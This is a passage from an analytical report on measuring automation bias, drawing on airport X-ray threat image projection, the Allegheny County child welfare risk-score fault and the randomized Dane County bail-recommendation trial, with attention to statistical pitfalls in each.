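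Reliability fell over the four years because hit rates rose. As more screeners approached the maximum score, the differences between them shrank faster than the random error did. For example, if true hit rates average 85 percent with a standard deviation of 5.5 points, the random error over 100 projections has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.15/100}$, or 3.6 points, and reliability is 0.70. If the average rises to 92 percent and the standard deviation of true hit rates falls to 3 points, the error shrinks to 2.7 points but reliability drops to 0.55, which makes it harder to tell which screeners are better even though each score is more precise.

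An earlier comparison fits this explanation. In *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) correlated screeners' hit rates on odd days with their hit rates on even days. For 333 people checking cabin bags, the correlation was only 0.33 over seven months. For 74 people checking hold baggage, it was 0.94 over 16 months. Nearly all the cabin screeners had very high hit rates, while the hold images were harder and the scores more spread out. The hold system also showed complete stored images of bags, so a given weapon always appeared in the same place among the same objects.

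An organisation needs far fewer planted cases per person to measure the error rate of its whole queue than to score individuals. If 100 screeners with an average hit rate of 85 percent each see 10 projections, the team's hit rate is accurate to within about 2 percentage points. Based on the reliability Buser and colleagues found in the first period, individual scores from 10 projections would have a reliability of only about 0.2.

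Even a reliable hit rate cannot separate sensitivity from criterion. Hofer and Schwaninger found that some cabin baggage screeners never raised an alarm on a bag without a projected image, while one did so on 19 percent of such bags. These alarms are an imperfect measure of false alarms because screeners also stop bags for real reasons, such as a large bottle of liquid. For hold baggage, the system could also show stored images of harmless bags, and alarms on those images gave a proper false alarm rate.

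### Covert tests with real objects

Buser and colleagues checked whether the scores reflect the detection of real weapons by comparing them with the results of covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint in their baggage. Screeners found 79 percent of the items, and those with higher hit rates on projections did better. After adjustment for the type of item, the difficulty of the test, the checkpoint and the machine, a hit rate one standard deviation higher was associated with 1.46 times the odds of finding an item (95 percent interval, about 1.25 to 1.72). Starting from a detection rate of 79 percent, that would correspond to a rate of about 85 percent.

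The paper contains some small inconsistencies. It gives the odds ratio as 1.481 in the text and 1.463 in a table, and only the second matches the published coefficient. It reports both 1,184 and 1,194 covert tests, and both 474 and 468 screeners, while its counts for guns, bombs, knives and other items add up to 1,483. These discrepancies are unlikely to change the conclusion that the two measures are related.

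The researchers averaged each screener's projection results from the six months before and the six months after a covert test, so the result does not strictly show that past scores predict later performance. The scores were also based on an average of 1,072 projections per screener. A score based on 100 would depend more on chance and should predict covert test results less well.

Screeners had higher hit rates on projected weapons than in covert tests, so a screener who catches 90 percent of projected weapons will probably catch a smaller share of real ones. Projection scores are therefore better for ranking screeners or tracking a team over time than for estimating how many real weapons get through.

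Covert tests can be unreliable too. In 2016 GAO, the American government's audit office, reported that the Transportation Security Administration had found that pass rates from one of its covert testing programmes were unreliable. Buser and colleagues also cite a study by Mitroff and colleagues that found a correlation of 0.31 between projection scores and covert tests in one dataset and no correlation in another.

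### Artefacts, familiarity and feedback

Projected weapons may be easier to find partly because some look artificial. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 professional screeners search for weapons in real projection images from an airport. Other screeners had already rated these images for two faults. In a placement artefact, the weapon appears to pass through a solid object, such as the heel of a shoe. In an alignment artefact, it lies at an odd angle to everything around it.

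Only alignment artefacts made weapons easier to find. They appeared in about one image in six and reduced the miss rate on those images by an estimated 6.5 percentage points. Without them, the airport's overall miss rate would rise from 11.7 to about 12.8 percent.

The choice of bag mattered much more. The software often projected weapons onto loose items in a tray or into simple bags, where they were easy to see. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out the simplest images, the detection rate was about 10 percentage points lower. A real attacker would probably choose a cluttered bag. Duolingo's fake alerts, attached to sessions picked at random, may have been too easy for a similar reason.

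Screeners may also come to recognise the stored images. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied used two libraries of about 1,000 images each, with every object shown from four angles, and replaced at least 10 percent of the images each year. At the average rate of 345 projections per half-year, a screener who stayed for all four years would have seen each object five or six times, which may be enough to recognise some of them. Hit rates rose, but screeners could also have improved through training and experience, and Buser and colleagues could not separate these explanations. Comparing hit rates on new and old images from the same period would help to distinguish recognition from general improvement.

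Feedback also changes what the test measures. Airports use projections partly to improve detection, by making weapons less rare (which counters the prevalence effect) and giving screeners immediate feedback. The hit rates therefore describe screeners who get regular practice and know that the software is testing them. The same people might miss more without projections, but the airport's data can't show how much more because everyone received the projections and the feedback.

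The messages could cause errors. If the only weapons screeners see are projections, they may assume that a bag is safe once a message indicates that it contains no projection. Buser and colleagues give this as one reason to continue covert tests.

Airports can hardly delay feedback on planted images, because a passenger is waiting for the bag and staff would otherwise search it for a weapon that does not exist. An organisation whose cases can wait could cancel the effects of planted errors without reviewers seeing, and withhold feedback until the measurement ends.

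### Adding an automatic detector

Threat image projection measures how well screeners detect weapons, not automation bias. The X-ray machines in the study by Buser and colleagues had no automatic explosives detection, so the miss rates are for screeners working unaided. To calculate automation bias, an airport would also need to know how often screeners miss the same weapons when a detector has failed to mark them.

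Bielby (2026) reported in *Smiths Detection's automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification* that an AI detector for prohibited items gained European certification in April 2026. An airport with such a detector could use the projection software to randomize whether the detector marks each planted weapon. The difference between screeners' detection rates for marked and unmarked weapons would include the benefit of a correct mark, so isolating automation bias also requires periods with the detector switched off.

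Screeners usually change position about every 20 minutes, so the airport could switch the detector on or off at random for each turn at the screen. It would have to tell screeners whether the detector was on, since they might otherwise rely on it when it was off. To protect passengers, a second screener could check the same bags with the detector on.

A large airport would soon have enough data. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied recorded about 25,000 projections a month. With 2,500 projections in each condition and miss rates near 12 percent, the estimated difference in miss rates would be accurate to within about 2 percentage points, if the projections are independent.

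Researchers have tried parts of this design in simulators. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, randomly assigned professional screeners to three groups and analysed results from 98 of them. All the weapons were inside electronic devices. The first group saw the devices in trays without a detector, the second saw them in trays with an explosives detector, and the third saw them inside packed bags with the same detector. The detector marked 12 of the 16 bombs.

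Screeners missed 60 percent of the unmarked bombs in trays and 82 percent of those in bags. The researchers attribute this to over-reliance on the detector, but they don't report how often the unaided group missed the same four bombs. Their other results suggest that automation bias explains only a small part of the 60 percent. Screeners with the detector found about 54 percent of all the bombs in trays, and those without it found fewer, so the unaided group missed at least 46 percent. If the four unmarked bombs were as hard to find as the rest, automation bias raised the miss rate by at most about 14 percentage points. The study had no unaided group for bombs in bags.

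Screeners missed more bombs by dismissing the detector's correct alarms than by overlooking bombs it had not marked. They dismissed 42 percent of correct alarms for bombs in trays and 54 percent for those in bags. In trays, they missed about five marked bombs per person, compared with 2.4 unmarked ones. Frequent false alarms may encourage screeners to dismiss correct ones. In the 2020 experiment *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, screeners ignored about half of the correct alarms on difficult targets when the detector also raised false alarms on 20 percent of harmless bags.

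A later experiment comes closer to measuring the effect of a wrong output. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025), 99 screeners searched for bombs, guns and knives with a detector designed to find only explosives. For one randomly chosen group, the detector never raised an alarm on images with a gun or knife, while for another it marked a harmless object in half of those images. Screeners who received these misleading marks had a detection rate for knives about 8 points lower.

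If the reported rates cover all the knives, and the marks affected only the images on which they appeared, the effect on those images would be about 16 points. However, a third group received misleading marks on only a quarter of the knife images, and it detected knives no better than the second group did. The marks may therefore have changed how people searched in general, or the estimates may be imprecise. The comparison group also had a working detector, so it is not a fully unaided baseline.

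The same experiment is further evidence that the 60 and 82 percent figures depend heavily on the task. The detector again marked three quarters of the bombs, but here the bombs were not built into electronic devices, and screeners found 90 to 93 percent of them. Screeners therefore missed at most 40 percent of the unmarked bombs, a limit that assumes every bomb they missed was unmarked.

None of these experiments took place at a working checkpoint. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, notes that most research on automatic detectors has used students in laboratories. CASRA (2025), a Swiss airport security research centre, has run an eye-tracking experiment to test whether officers do worse when a detector misses a weapon, and whether they pay less attention than they would without the detector. CASRA had not yet analysed the data when it announced the experiment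 in June 2025.

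## Wrong risk scores at a child welfare hotline

Duolingo and the airports planted their test cases, but in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault gave child welfare workers some wrong risk scores during live work. The fault was a natural experiment because it changed the scores for some cases without a researcher arranging it, and the correct scores could be calculated later. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used it to test whether workers could tell when a score was wrong.

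### The hotline and the fault

Hotline workers take calls about possible neglect or abuse and decide whether to "screen in" the family, which means sending a social worker to investigate. One call, or referral, may concern several children.

In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Two models used government records to estimate how likely each child was to be removed from home and how likely the hotline was to receive another call about the child. The tool turned each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and showed the worker the highest score of any child on the referral. If any child scored 18 or more for removal, the tool labelled the referral a "mandatory" screen-in. Workers could screen out these families only with a supervisor's approval.

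The database queries for live calls wrongly returned zero for some of the models' inputs. The models could therefore score a family with a long history of contact with child welfare services as if it had none. Workers could still see the correct records. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that the fault lasted until February 2019 and that workers did not know about it.

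De-Arteaga and colleagues used data from January 2015 to December 2017. They left out referrals without a score and referrals where workers had no choice, such as those with allegations the county must investigate by law. This left 27,575 records, one per child, from 11,802 referrals.

| Referrals | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| Correct score was mandatory, before the tool | 58% |
| Correct score was mandatory, after the tool | 71% |
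| Mandatory label shown | 66% |
| Mandatory label shown by mistake | 57% |
| Shown score of 11 to 15, too low | Almost 60% |
| Shown score of 11 to 15, correct or too high | About 30% |

Workers screened in about 45 percent of all referrals both before and after the tool was introduced, so the rise from 58 to 71 percent suggests that the tool influenced them. Its errors could have misled them only if they took some account of it.

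### Scores that were too low

At shown scores of 11 to 15, workers screened in families whose risk the tool had underestimated about twice as often as the others. If they had simply followed the tool, they would have screened in the same share of families at a given shown score, whether or not it was correct. Their choices also look sound, because after investigating, the county opened a case for more than half of the families with underestimated risk in this range and for 15 percent of the others.

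Workers were using other information, but this does not rule out omission errors. The comparison uses different families with the same displayed score, and neither group has a baseline for decisions made without the tool. If workers would have screened in 75 percent of the underestimated families without the tool, the low scores reduced that share by 15 points, but if they would have screened in 60 percent, the low scores had no effect.

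Workers may also have ignored these scores without noticing they were wrong. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that caseworkers disregarded middling scores but paid attention to extreme ones. Ignoring a score protects workers from its errors, but they also lose any benefit it could have offered.

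A closer comparison is limited to families whose correct score was mandatory. Workers screened in about the same share of these families whatever score they saw, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low. This would be strong evidence against omission errors if the fault had affected cases at random, but it did not. The same researchers reanalyzed the data in a second paper with the same main title and found that case characteristics partly predicted the errors (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022).

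Underestimated families seem to have been at higher risk than even their correct scores suggested. In the second paper's linear model, workers screened them in about 9 percentage points more often than other families with the same correct score. Once screened in, they were about 17 percentage points more likely to receive services or have an old case reopened. Workers apparently responded to the extra risk, but they might have responded more strongly if the tool had not shown them a low score.

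The missing labels are another reason for doubt. Of 2,849 referrals that should have carried the mandatory label, 1,958 did not. Among those of the 2,849 whose risk was underestimated, workers screened in referrals without the label an estimated 4.5 percentage points less often than referrals with it (95 percent interval, about 2.5 to 6.5). If the same difference applied to all 1,958, it would mean about 88 fewer investigations in 17 months.

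Fogliato and colleagues nevertheless conclude that workers avoided omission errors, because they still screened in these families more often than families with correct scores. That is good evidence that workers did not blindly follow the tool, but it does not rule out harm from the missing labels. Some of the 4.5 points may also reflect procedure rather than workers' beliefs, since they no longer needed approval to screen out a family without the label.

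### Labels shown by mistake

The fall from 66 to 57 percent could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence for De-Arteaga and colleagues' reading that workers were more likely to override the mandatory label when it was wrong. The second paper, whose sample differs slightly, has only 41 referrals with a wrong label, which puts the 95 percent interval around the 57 percent figure at about 42 to 71 percent.

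Even taken at face value, the difference is small. Workers rejected 43 percent of wrong labels and about 34 percent of right ones, which gives a $d'$ of about 0.24, compared with at least 1.3 for Duolingo's proctors. The low $d'$ means that workers barely distinguished right labels from wrong ones, but their decisions may still have been sound. A correctly calculated label can be a poor reason to investigate because the tool predicts only certain risks, and the county did not expect workers to follow it every time.

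The 57 percent overstates the bias, because workers would have screened in some of these families anyway. In the second paper's linear model, a wrong label raised the chance of a screen-in by an estimated 13 percentage points, with an interval from about 1 to 25. If that estimate applies here, workers would have screened in about 44 percent of these families without the label. In the paper's main model, which is logistic, the interval for the label's effect just includes zero.

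The families' outcomes support the same conclusion. Those screened in after a wrong label were less likely than similar families to receive services or have an old case reopened. But 57 percent of 41 families is only about 23, so a few different outcomes could change the result.

Fogliato and colleagues describe these results as a "slight tendency" towards automation bias when the label appeared. The need for a supervisor's approval may explain part of this tendency. A worker who doubted the label but did not want to ask a supervisor would leave the same log entry as one who believed it. The typing requirement in the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues had a similar effect.

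At 13 percentage points each, the 41 wrong labels would have caused about five unnecessary investigations, while the missing labels may have prevented 88 investigations. Both figures are rough, but the gap between them shows why a deployer should multiply the effect of each kind of error by the number of times it occurs before deciding which to tackle first.

### Why workers did not follow the score blindly

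De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that two features of the hotline helped. Workers had access to the correct records, and many had learned to interpret them before the tool existed. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a similar tool outside Allegheny, also reports that workers could look up nearly all of the tool's inputs.

Cheng and Chouldechova tested the second explanation with 14,475 referrals from December 2016 to July 2018. Among referrals without a mandatory label, they compared those scored too low with those scored correctly, adjusting for the shown score and the details of the case. Workers who had done the job before the tool arrived screened in the referrals scored too low about 14 percentage points more often than those scored correctly. The difference was 15 points for workers hired afterwards.

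Training before the tool's introduction was therefore not essential, although newer workers may have learned from experienced colleagues. Newer workers followed the score slightly more closely overall. Their screen-in rate rose by 1.1 percentage points with each extra point on the 20-point scale, compared with 0.8 for senior workers.

Experience seems to have mattered more in an earlier natural experiment in Maryland's courts. In *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2011) used mistakes in the worksheets that calculate recommended sentences. They report that about 10 percent of the recommendations were wrong. They found no evidence that recommendations influenced sentences for property crimes, which judges see often. For rarer crimes with more complicated sentencing, both right and wrong recommendations had more influence. The two studies measure different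 kinds of experience, since even a newly hired hotline worker handles hundreds of similar calls.

Hotline workers corrected much less for scores that were too high than for scores that were too low. Across all referrals, Cheng and Chouldechova found that workers screened in overestimated families about 4 percentage points less often than correctly scored families with the same displayed score, and underestimated families 12 points more often. Workers may find it easier to notice a troubling record that the score missed than to recognise that a high score has no good basis. They may also consider it worse to miss a child in danger than to investigate a family unnecessarily, which would be a matter of criterion rather than sensitivity.

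Most of the errors were also small. The second paper's counts imply that the shown score was exactly right for only 22 percent of referrals, but it was off by more than five points in just 10 percent of cases. A worker who sees a 13 instead of a 14 is unlikely to notice the error or decide differently because of it. Counting every such difference as a machine error would make workers look more resistant to wrong outputs than they are.

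The tool has also changed since the fault. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024) describes a "low-risk protocol" for referrals with a score of 12 or less and no child under seven. For these referrals, the software now selects a screen-out by default, which supervisors can override. During the period De-Arteaga and colleagues studied, the software displayed a low score but did not select a default. A wrongly low score could do more harm under the new protocol, so the older results are a poor guide to omission errors today.

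### Preparing to learn from the next fault

The Allegheny fault is useful evidence because the data included both the score each worker saw and the score the tool should have produced. Many systems keep only the latest version of a score. If a repair overwrites the old values, reviewers will appear to have seen the correct scores all along, and a decision that followed a wrong score will look like an unexplained human error.

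A deployer that wants to measure automation bias after a future fault needs to keep the following records.

| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The output exactly as the reviewer saw it, including labels and warnings | Identifies which decisions followed a wrong output |
| The recomputed output, in a separate field, with the software version and the date of the data | Gives the size and direction of each error |
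| The input values that the software used at the time | Separates software faults from records that people updated later |
| The reviewer's first decision, any request for approval and the supervisor's answer | Helps separate agreement with the machine from reluctance to challenge it |
| Which source records the reviewer opened, and when | Helps to test whether checking the records led reviewers to catch errors |
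| Whether the reviewer had a free choice | Allows analysts to exclude decisions that the machine could not have influenced |
| Later outcomes, including for cases the reviewer closed | Provides a check on whether the decision was right |

The input values matter because not every mismatch in Allegheny came from the fault. For example, the person recorded as the alleged perpetrator could change after the call, which would change the recomputed score even if the original had been correct when the worker saw it.

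The deployer should also keep a working copy of the faulty software. Neither the county nor the researchers could reproduce the Allegheny fault, so they could not calculate what the faulty tool would have shown for calls before August 2016. If they had been able to, they could have found older referrals that would have received a wrong mandatory label and checked how often workers screened them in without any tool. If that rate were 45 percent, for example, the 57 percent rate after the tool's introduction would imply a bias of about 12 percentage points.

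This baseline would still be imperfect, because the tool also changed how workers treated other families. Fogliato and colleagues found that workers screened in 61 percent of families without a correct mandatory score before the tool and 49 percent afterwards. If workers had become less willing to investigate such families in general, the earlier baseline would be too high and would understate the bias. Randomised withholding avoids this problem because its baseline comes from the same period.

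Reliable case identifiers are just as important. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated their earlier study of the Allegheny tool after the county sent them updated data. The new data identified individual children and families with active cases more reliably, and the researchers also changed which referrals they excluded. The tool alone had been 4.5 points more accurate than workers using it in the first analysis, but was 2 points less accurate in the second. Their main findings on racial disparities held, but they no longer thought the data could settle whether the tool or the workers were more accurate.

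## Bail recommendations withheld at random

A trial of bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin, used randomised withholding, which means hiding the machine's output on a random share of cases. Those cases provide a baseline for decisions made without the output during the same months. The Allegheny data had no such baseline for hotline workers' decisions.

When someone is arrested in Dane County, a court official called a commissioner decides how they can leave jail before trial. The commissioner can set a signature bond, which requires no payment up front, or cash bail, which the person must deposit before release. In 2017 the county introduced the Public Safety Assessment. It uses a person's criminal record, current charge and age to score their risk of missing court and of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and to flag a raised risk of violence. A second formula, adapted to local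 policy, turns the scores into a recommendation.

In the trial reported in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered the cases as they came in. Staff gave the commissioner and both lawyers a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them if the number was even, but the software blocked printing if it was odd. Nobody could choose a case's number. The court clerk usually read it aloud, so everyone in the room could notice if a printout was missing.

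One commissioner, Jason Hanson, heard the overwhelming majority of cases during the trial, which ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, so the results mostly describe his decisions. At least one other commissioner took part, since Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* shows Brian Asmus deciding bail in May 2018. Other commissioners might follow recommendations much more or much less often than Hanson, and more of his cases would not show whether they do.

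### How much the printout changed decisions

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from the first year of the trial, using only each person's first case. The software calculated a recommendation for every case, even when the commissioner did not see it, so the researchers could compare agreement with the recommendation in both groups. The table gives their counts and intervals calculated from those counts.

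| Recommendation | Agreement when hidden | Agreement when shown | Rise, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) | 8.3 (0.8 to 15.8) |
| Signature bond | 510 of 599 (85.1%) | 543 of 613 (88.6%) | 3.4 (−0.4 to 7.2) |
| All | 659 of 943 (69.9%) | 716 of 948 (75.5%) | 5.6 (1.7 to 9.6) |

An ordinary log would contain only the "shown" column, where agreement is 75.5 percent. But commissioners also agreed with 69.9 percent of the recommendations they could not see, so showing the printout raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). Treating the raw agreement rate as a measure of influence would have overstated that influence by a factor of about 13. The factor would have been about 6 for cash-bail recommendations and 26 for signature bonds, which commissioners usually chose anyway.

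We also can't tell from a single case whether the assessment changed the decision. The Associated Press (2019) reported that Asmus called one decision "a close call" and said he would go along with the assessment, but he might have chosen the same bond without it.

The overall rate of cash bail, by contrast, understates the printout's influence. It was 25.2 percent with the printout hidden and 25.6 percent with it shown, because the printout seems to have pushed some decisions towards cash bail and about as many away from it. The 5.6 points are also a net figure, which could result from the printout moving 8 percent of decisions towards the recommendation and 2.4 percent away from it.

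The influence was larger for some groups. In the full trial, 45 percent of people with a score of 5 for new crime received a signature bond when the commissioner had the printout, compared with 58 percent when the commissioner did not (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*). Overall, though, the trial fits the wider evidence on courts, which Dyevre (2026) sums up in *Man and Machine* as "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

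Measuring only the choice between bond and bail may miss some of the printout's influence. Greiner and colleagues found that the variance of bail amounts was about half as large with the printout as without it, and they describe this change as strong. But their test is reliable only for amounts that roughly follow a bell curve. Most of the amounts were zero and the largest was $1 million, so a few extreme cases could have produced the difference.

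Even the 5.6 points may not measure deference to the recommendation. Hanson told the researchers that he looked first at the risk of missing court and the record of missed hearings, then at whether the person had another case pending. He paid less attention to the recommendation because he doubted that it was based on evidence. He also often asked the lawyers why they disagreed with the printout, so the printout could have affected his decision through their arguments. To measure the effect of a recommendation alone, a deployer would have to keep the supporting information on the screen in both groups.

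### Outcomes that cash bail hides

More agreement with the recommendations is an improvement only if they are better than the decisions they replace. To test whether they are, Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds of wrong decision. One is a signature bond for someone who then misses court or commits a crime. The other is cash bail for someone who would have appeared in court and committed no crime on a signature bond.

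The second kind is impossible to count directly, because nobody learns how a person given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which cases have a known outcome. It affects many review queues. A bank that blocks a payment, for example, may never learn whether the payment was genuine.

Random assignment makes it possible to compare the two groups anyway. Take new crime as the outcome, and let $z$ be 1 for cases with the printout and 0 for cases without it. Define these shares of all cases in a group:

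- $m_z$ is the share who got a signature bond and committed a new crime.
- $g_z$ is the share who got a signature bond and did not.
- $u_z$ is the share who got cash bail but would not have committed a new crime on a signature bond.
- $n$ is the share who would not have committed a new crime on a signature bond, whatever the commissioner decided.

The records give $m_z$ and $g_z$, but not $u_z$ or $n$. Because the case number decided who was in which group, $n$ should be the same in both, apart from chance. Everyone counted in $n$ got either a signature bond or cash bail, so

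$$n = g_z + u_z, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad u_z = n - g_z$$

The total error rate in each group is

$$E_z = m_z + u_z = m_z + n - g_z$$

Subtracting one group's rate from the other's removes the unknown $n$:

$$E_1 - E_0 = (m_1 - m_0) - (g_1 - g_0)$$

The records contain everything on the right-hand side, so we can calculate the difference between the two groups' error rates even though we don't know either rate. The cancellation also works if an organisation gives more weight to one kind of error than the other.

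*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports counts from an earlier version of the same data that can illustrate this. Without the printout, 211 of 943 people got a signature bond and committed a new crime, and 494 got one and did not. With it, the counts were 202 and 503 of 948. The table shows results for two values of $n$, with changes calculated before rounding.

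| Share of all cases | Printout hidden | Printout shown | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 22.4% | 21.3% | −1.1 |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 52.4% | 53.1% | +0.7 |
| Unnecessary cash bail, if $n$ is 60% | 7.6% | 6.9% | −0.7 |
| All errors, if $n$ is 60% | 30.0% | 28.2% | −1.7 |
| Unnecessary cash bail, if $n$ is 70% | 17.6% | 16.9% | −0.7 |
| All errors, if $n$ is 70% | 40.0% | 38.2% | −1.7 |

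The error rate depends heavily on $n$, but the change is 1.7 points in both cases. A simple 95 percent interval runs from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 5.5, so these counts alone are compatible with either improvement or harm. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the updated data and adjusted for details of each case, which can make such estimates more precise. They found no statistically significant change in total errors or in either kind of error for missed hearings, new crimes or new violent crimes.

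The full trial also found no effect on outcomes. New crime followed in 28 percent of cases with the printout and 27 percent without it. Hanson believed the assessment improved his decisions and had said he would be "astonished" if it had no effect on such outcomes. Users' impressions are therefore a poor substitute for comparing cases with and without the assessment.

### The assumptions behind the comparison

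The cancellation requires that the printout affect people's later behaviour only through the bail decision. Imai and colleagues consider this reasonable because an arrested person would not care, and might not know, whether the commissioner had a printout. However, Greiner and colleagues report that commissioners and lawyers discussed the printout openly in court. It also affected supervision after release, because the pretrial office normally used the level recommended on the printout when there was one and made its own judgement otherwise.

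If the recommended supervision itself prevented some crimes, $n$ would be higher in the group with the printout and would no longer cancel. A difference of only 2 points would turn the 1.7-point fall in errors into a small rise. A review queue would have the same problem if a hidden output still affected how the case was handled later, for example by sending it to a different team.

The definition of a correct decision is also narrow. Cash bail counts as correct for anyone who would have committed a crime on a signature bond, even if that person would have committed it on cash bail too. Danser and colleagues estimate that bail decisions changed the behaviour of only about 5 percent of people, so many cash bails counted as correct would not have prevented the crime. The researchers suggest this as one reason the printout did not improve outcomes, along with the assessment's weak ability to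 separate high-risk from low-risk people.

### From influence to automation bias

Randomised withholding measures a machine's influence across all cases, whether its output was right or wrong. Automation bias is the influence of the wrong outputs, so measuring it also requires knowing which outputs were wrong. In Allegheny, researchers could identify wrong scores by recalculating them. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues define a cash-bail recommendation as wrong if the person would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, but nobody can check that for people who got cash bail.

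The derivation still gets part of the way. If all the shares now refer only to people with a cash-bail recommendation, then

$$\text{automation bias} = \frac{u_1 - u_0}{n} = \frac{g_0 - g_1}{n}$$

Automation bias is the number of extra errors per recommendation divided by the share of recommendations that were wrong. The records give the first number but only a range for the second. Suppose that 6 of the 8.3 extra cash bails per 100 recommendations went to people who would have stayed out of trouble. Automation bias would then be 10 percentage points if 60 of the 100 recommendations were wrong, and 7.5 points if 80 were. In both cases 6 people per 100 recommendations would be harmed, and for many deployers that number matters more than the rate.

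A deployer can often do better by finding the right answers independently, for example through blinded re-review, in which someone who sees neither the machine's output nor the first decision judges the case again. Re-reviewing a random sample of cases with the output shown and cases with it hidden would identify wrong outputs without relying on outcomes that the decision made impossible to observe. The main difficulty is getting enough wrong outputs to study. If the machine is wrong on 2 percent of cases, 1,000 cases with the output hidden will include only about 20 errors.

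The design has a clear advantage over planted errors because the mistakes are the machine's own and occur at their normal rate. It also covers omission errors, provided reviewers know when the machine has not checked a case.

### Spillover between cases

The same commissioner handled cases with and without the printout, so experience with one group could affect decisions in the other. Hanson said that as he got to know the assessment, he became better at guessing parts of the hidden scores. He could also remember earlier printouts about people who were arrested again. Using only each person's first case prevents him from relying on remembered printouts about that person, but not from guessing the scores.

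Spillover of this kind makes the two groups more alike, so the trial would underestimate the printout's influence. If what Hanson had learned raised agreement on hidden recommendations from 67 to 70 percent, for example, the full influence would be nearly 9 points rather than 5.6. But if reviewers come to depend on a machine and make worse decisions without it, comparison with the hidden cases will make the machine look more useful than comparison with people who had never used it.

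Imai and colleagues tested whether decisions depended on how many cases had come with a printout on the previous hearing day. They found no sign of this (p = 0.71), but their simulations showed that the test would reliably detect only a large effect, with the odds of a harsher decision about 2.7 times as high after a day when every case had a printout as after a day when none did. The test also could not detect gradual learning, because what Hanson learned over months would affect his decisions regardless of how many printouts he had seen the day before.

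A deployer could look for gradual learning by checking whether the gap between the two groups shrinks over time. It could also assign whole teams to work with or without the machine, which would prevent most spillover. This requires many teams, since two teams may differ for reasons unrelated to the machine. It was impossible in Dane County because one commissioner heard nearly all the cases.

### The ethics of withholding

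An objection to this design is that hiding the printout denies some people a tool that might help them, but hiding it can also spare others cash bail. If the estimates in the first table are right, showing the printout in the 943 hidden cases would have led to about 21 more signature bonds among people with a signature-bond recommendation and about 29 more cash bails among people with a cash-bail recommendation. No one knew in advance which effect would be larger.

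This uncertainty is the best argument for the trial, which Harvard's ethics board approved. People in the hidden group got the county's usual hearing, and the alternative was to use an untested recommendation on everyone without learning its effects. The argument would be stronger if the county had waited for the trial's results. Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in a memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, that staff would print assessments for all eligible defendants from January 2020. Danser and colleagues did not report the final results until January 2024.

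Withholding a machine's output is harder to justify once there is good evidence that it prevents serious harm. Hiding a reliable warning about a dangerous drug interaction, for example, could injure a patient. A deployer can instead have reviewers record a decision before they see the output, as radiologists did in the Milan experiment. This gives an unaided judgement on every case without denying anyone the machine's help. However, reviewers who know that an answer is coming may put less effort into their first decision, which would lead the deployer to underestimate both their unaided accuracy and the bias.

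### When randomising is impossible

Some organisations can't hide outputs at random, perhaps because a regulator requires the machine's check on every case. Ben-Michael and colleagues point to earlier studies that instead used the thresholds at which an algorithm's advice changes, or the staggered introduction of a tool.

A threshold helps isolate the effect of the machine's advice because cases just above and just below it should be nearly identical otherwise. Suppose software flags payments with a risk score of at least 0.80. If reviewers block 42 percent of payments that score just above 0.80 and 30 percent of those just below, the flag probably accounts for most of the 12-point gap. The comparison works only if nothing else changes at 0.80 and nobody can adjust a score to avoid the flag. It also requires a finely graded score, since people who score 4 and 5 on a six-point scale may differ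 a lot in risk.

The result applies only to cases near the threshold, where the machine's advice may be least certain. It also compares flagged cases with unflagged ones, and the machine was in use for both, so the lower group does not provide an unaided baseline.

In a staggered roll-out, teams start using the machine on different dates, and those still waiting provide the comparison. The deployer must first run the software without showing reviewers its outputs, to measure how often their decisions already agree with it. If agreement then rises from 70 to 78 percent in a team that gets the machine, and from 70 to 73 percent over the same months in teams still waiting, the machine's estimated influence is 5 points. This assumes that agreement would have changed by the same amount in all the teams without the machine, which is more plausible if the deployer chooses the order of the teams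 at random.

A before-and-after comparison is much weaker evidence. Around the time Dane County introduced its assessment, it also cut the average wait for a first hearing from more than 65 hours to about 48, stopped requiring drug tests for every defendant and began sending text reminders of court dates. Any of these changes could have affected outcomes. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* evaluates a similar package of changes in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. The county released more defendants without an increase in missed hearings or new charges, but that result reflects the assessment and the related policy changes together, so it cannot show how much the assessment itself influenced judges.

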